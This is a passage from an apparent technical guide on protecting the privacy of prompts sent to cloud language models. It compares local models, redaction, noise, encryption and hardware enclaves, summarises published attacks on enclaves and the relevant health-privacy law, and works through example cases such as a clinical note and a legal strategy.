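Larger open models come closer to cloud models at finding sensitive text. Qwen3.5, with 397 billion parameters, almost matched GPT-5.4. At one byte per weight it needs about 400 GB of memory, which takes three of Nvidia's B200 data-centre cards. A hospital group or a large law firm could afford that, but a single clinic probably could not.

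Local models also reduce the need for encrypted inference, because a good workstation can run an open model with 13 billion parameters, the largest size anyone has run under full cryptographic protection. Encryption is therefore most useful when the provider will not release the weights.

The user's machine has to be secure too. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) showed in *I Know What You Said* that traces a local model leaves in the processor's cache can expose both the prompt and the answer. An organisation should not run its private model on hardware shared with untrusted software.

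### Enclaves and their overhead

An enclave computes on readable text, inside hardware that is supposed to keep the server's owner out. A request takes four steps:

1. The server starts a virtual machine, and the processor encrypts that machine's memory with a key that the host's software never receives.
2. The processor computes a fingerprint of the software in the virtual machine and signs it with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. This is known as attestation.
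3. The user's device checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with the one it expects, and encrypts the prompt for that machine.
4. The virtual machine decrypts the prompt and runs the model. On recent Nvidia cards, the protection extends to the graphics card and its connections.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) switched this protection on and off on one machine with eight B200 cards. With it on, well-configured software lost about 1% to 3% of its throughput, and standard software lost 30% to 40%. The arithmetic on the card runs at full speed, but each command sent to it takes about 12 microseconds longer. In a synthetic test with about 181 commands per token, the protection made the model take 2.41 times as long. Combining the commands into one reduced this to 1.04 times.

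Confidential computing may slow a rented machine more than a carefully tuned one. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, tested two models on an older Nvidia card in Google's cloud. The first token arrived 22% and 28% later. Total throughput fell by 15% and 17%, which the paper reports as 17.7% and 21.1% because it divides by the reduced throughput. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025) reports a loss of 4% to 8% on the same type of card. Even with a 40% loss of throughput, a ten-second answer would take about 17 seconds, while MPC or HE could take hours.

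Apple introduced its version, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests that its devices cannot handle. At first it ran only on Apple's own chips, and its security depends on published software and checks by the user's device. In June 2026 Apple extended it to Google's data centres, using Nvidia cards and Intel's enclave technology, TDX. According to Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, the design adds other safeguards to the enclaves. For example, Apple lists the machines in a cryptographically verifiable ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones, and it requires evidence from two independent vendors for critical components.

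Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, reverse-engineered the software on Apple's devices. The software followed the published protocol, but the servers accepted "one-time" tokens two to five times and skipped a signature check. Those flaws concern who may use the service, not whether Apple can read prompts. Apple's model was also weaker than its rivals, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview beat it by 17% to 23% on a general knowledge test. The team saw no change in Apple's model during its tests, which ran from December 2025 to early March 2026, although a new one was announced in January.

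Google launched its equivalent, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. It combines AMD's enclave technology, SEV-SNP, with Google's own AI chips. Those chips do not run a standard enclave, but Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) describes their protection as comparable. The system discards user data when a session ends. NCC Group's *Public Report* (2025) records 100 person-days of outside review of selected parts. At launch, Google was still planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

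Both services support features on the companies' own devices, so a clinic that wants to send its own prompts would have to rent enclave servers or find a provider that runs a model on them.

### Attacks on enclaves, and what the vendors replied

Several attacks need physical access to the server. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, a device that records the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. The Hacker News (2025) reported that it cost under $1,000 and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, in some cases including the keys that sign attestation reports. A provider with such a signing key could falsely attest that an unprotected machine, including one with an Nvidia card, is secure. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that such physical attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory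 Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a cheaper and more capable attack. It uses a small circuit board, built from $159 of parts, that makes a server's memory silently ignore selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. On Intel systems, this let the team forge the attestation of a virtual machine they controlled. An attacker needs brief physical access once to install the board, which the team suggests could come through a rogue technician, tampering during delivery or a government order.

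Other attacks use only software. *TDXRay* (Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues, 2026) showed how a malicious host can follow which parts of memory an Intel enclave accesses. This threatens prompts because a tokeniser looks up each word in a table, and the pattern of lookups can reveal the words. In response to *TDXRay*, Intel (2026) advises developers to prevent this in the software inside the enclave. AMD describes the techniques as already known and out of scope for its own product.

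*New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (The Hacker News, November 2026) covers two attacks on SEV-SNP, the AMD technology that Google uses. With Mior, an attacker who controls the server's firmware and host software can read and change an enclave's memory and fake its attestation. Mior worked in all 1,000 attempts on one lab machine. Skyfall recovered a disk-encryption key from a test machine. AMD has released processor fixes, but it planned to send server makers the matching firmware in November for Skyfall and in December for Mior, so some servers may still be vulnerable.

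Attestation also has a flaw that chip updates don't fix. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes how an attacker can let a device verify a genuine enclave and then divert its connection to a different machine. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation evidence to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affects Meta's enclave service for WhatsApp.

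An enclave therefore makes spying much harder for the provider's staff and keeps prompts out of ordinary logs. A determined provider can still read them, because it owns the building and the machines. Andreoletti and colleagues still recommend enclaves as the practical choice today, followed by designs that add cryptography, with HE as the long-term aim.

### Redacted, noised and encrypted text in health-privacy law

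Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a redacted note is still personal data for the clinic, which holds the table of stand-ins. In September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that such data might not be personal for a recipient who cannot reasonably identify anyone. The ruling would not help with Joan Hebden's note, because her job and diagnosis single her out, and Recital 26 of the GDPR lists singling a person out as one means of identifying them.

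The regulation does not set a value for ε. In a 2014 opinion on anonymisation, the EU's data protection authorities said that noised data should be judged by whether a reader can still single people out, link their records or infer facts about them. The same opinion classes encryption as pseudonymisation, so a clinic that sends encrypted data still has its legal duties.

Under the Privacy Rule of HIPAA, the US health-privacy law, a clinic can free a record from the rule's restrictions in two ways. It can remove 18 kinds of identifier, as long as it does not know that the remaining information could identify the patient, or it can have an expert certify that the risk of identification is very small. Occupation is not among the 18, but in its de-identification guidance the Department of Health and Human Services uses a former president of the state university as an example of a patient whom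 a clinic would know to be identifiable by occupation. "Harbour pilot" beside a very rare disease seems similar. Noised text would normally need an expert's certification, because noise does not reliably remove the listed identifiers.

Encryption does not exempt the clinic from the US rules either. Under the department's guidance on cloud computing, a company that handles encrypted health records without the key is still a "business associate" and needs a contract. With the right contract, a US clinic may also send readable records. Under both sets of rules, the technical methods supplement the contract and seldom replace it.

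### Six questions, in order

A user can usually settle on a method by answering these questions in order:

1. Can a model on hardware the user controls do the task well enough? If so, the search is over, because no other option removes the provider. Trying 20 typical prompts on an open model takes an afternoon.
2. Is the secret a few items that software can find, or the content as a whole? To check, redact a sample and ask a colleague whom it is about or what the writer intends. If the colleague can tell, treat the whole text as secret and go to question 4.
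3. Does the task need the hidden values? If it does not, redact them. If an approximate number will do, Preempt's approach of noising only the numbers is better, and if the task only does arithmetic on a figure, a placeholder works and the user's software can do the sum. A diagnosis on which the model must give advice cannot be hidden in any of these ways.
4. Will the provider cooperate? A user with an ordinary text interface can only alter the words. MPC, HE and enclaves all need the provider to run something different.
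5. How long can the user wait? An enclave answers in seconds. Cryptographic methods suit a label for a short text, or work that can run overnight, but rarely a long answer. Agyemang and colleagues put practical HE for models of 7 billion parameters five to ten years away. That already looks too cautious, given Park and colleagues' figure of one second per token on eight graphics cards with a short encrypted passage.
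6. Does the user need a proof? If a contract and a hardware barrier are enough, use an enclave. If the provider itself is the threat, only encryption will do, and if encryption is too slow or the model too large, the text should not leave the building. Noise has a proof too, but at settings that leave text usable, the proof permits near-certain guesses.

Agyemang and colleagues choose a method by the leak rate a user can tolerate: redaction alone for up to 25%, local routing with redaction and rewriting for up to 5%, and local models or enclaves for zero. This works for bulk text in which every item matters about equally, but works badly for a single document, where one surviving detail can identify the person.

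### Translating a letter that contains names

Redaction suits translation, since a text can be translated without identifying the people in it. Detection takes 13 to 38 milliseconds, while a typical call to the model takes about nine seconds. In Preempt's tests, changing the names lowered the English-to-German translation score only from 0.287 to 0.278. Pseudonyms that match each person's sex work better than placeholders here, because French and German grammar often depends on a person's sex.

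Preempt's detector caught 97% of private items. At that rate, it has an 11% chance of missing at least one name in a letter with four, if the misses are independent, so someone should read the letter before sending it.

Noise does worse in every respect. With character-level noise at ε = 5.5, the model failed to restore 30% of the ordinary words, and a reader who does not know the target language would not notice the resulting errors. PUMA, an MPC system, would take about 14 hours to generate 300 tokens. If the letter's story would identify the people even without their names, the user should translate it with a local model.

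### Sorting thousands of messages by topic

A company that wants to sort 10,000 customer messages by topic may not need the cloud. BERT-base takes about 0.09 seconds per short text on one graphics card, so it could finish in about 15 minutes on the company's own machine. The company would first have to train it on examples that people have already sorted.

If the company has to use a provider's model, it can redact its prompts with almost no loss of accuracy. In Saha and colleagues' test on court cases, the best classifier scored 0.86 both with and without typed placeholders. The main weakness of redaction is that it can miss personal details. In Krčo and colleagues' tests, 77% of people were still identifiable after redaction when their details appeared in slang or odd formats.

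Local differential privacy (LDP) has its best chance of beating redaction on this job, because it adds noise without having to recognise identifiers, and a text's topic can remain clear even when many words change. On mental health posts, word-level noise lowered the classification score from 71.8 to 68.5 at ε = 20 and to 63.4 at ε = 1. A company that can accept that loss should first check how many words its software actually changes, then attack the output as a provider might.

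MPC is a good option when the provider's classifier is secret and the messages are sensitive throughout, as in a helpline's inbox. With both machines in the same building, CrypTen took 9.1 seconds per text, or about 25 hours for 10,000 texts, and batching would shorten that. Unlike MPC, HE needs no second operator. At 149 seconds per text, HE would take 17 days on one card for the same 10,000 texts and cost about $1,500, though faster software has since cut the time to about three days.

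### Summarising the clinical note

Joan Hebden's note fails the colleague test in question 2 because her job and diagnosis still identify her after redaction. Hiding either would leave little to summarise.

Character-level noise does not solve the problem, because at ε = 5.5 it would leave the salary intact only 14% of the time, yet the provider could often restore the diagnosis.

HE would keep everything secret. A 60-token summary would take a little over a minute on Park and colleagues' newer hardware and about 34 minutes on their earlier cards. But the model they ran, Llama 2 7B, fits on one of those eight cards, so the clinic would do better to buy one card and run a newer open model of that size itself. Such a model can easily summarise four lines.

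A small model may miss something important in a long, complicated patient history. In that case, the clinic could redact the names and numbers, then use a larger model in an enclave under a contract that meets the legal requirements. Redaction adds milliseconds of delay and limits the damage if the enclave fails.

Noise suits research on thousands of notes better, where no single patient's details have to be right. In Baroud and colleagues' tests, adding noise to only the indirect identifiers cut an attacker's correct matches from 99.3% to 8.0% and left predictions of medical procedures as good as before.

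### Asking about a secret legal strategy

If a law firm asks whether to settle a case before its weakest witness has to testify, the prompt reveals that the firm has a weak witness and is thinking of settling, even if every name is replaced. The provider may also be able to identify the case from the dispute itself. Rewriting the prompt does not solve this, because in Jeon and colleagues' test the rewriting that removed the most secrets also lost most of the harmless facts.

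Adding noise cannot hide the strategy, because the strategy is the meaning of the text. If the noisy text is still clear enough for the model to assess the argument, the provider can read the argument too.

MPC and HE do protect the meaning, which is their clearest advantage over redaction. But PUMA would again need about 14 hours for 300 tokens, and Park and colleagues' faster system hides only the last 128 tokens of the prompt, fewer than a description of the case would need. The firm also wants the best model available, but it would get advice from one with 7 billion parameters.

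The firm should therefore run the strongest open model it can on its own hardware. If that is too expensive, it can rent an enclave from a company with no interest in the case and check the attestation itself. It should not rent one if the opponent is a government that could order access to the data centre. A firm with neither option can still ask a cloud model general questions about the law on settlement and witness evidence without disclosing the facts, but its choice of questions will reveal something about the case.
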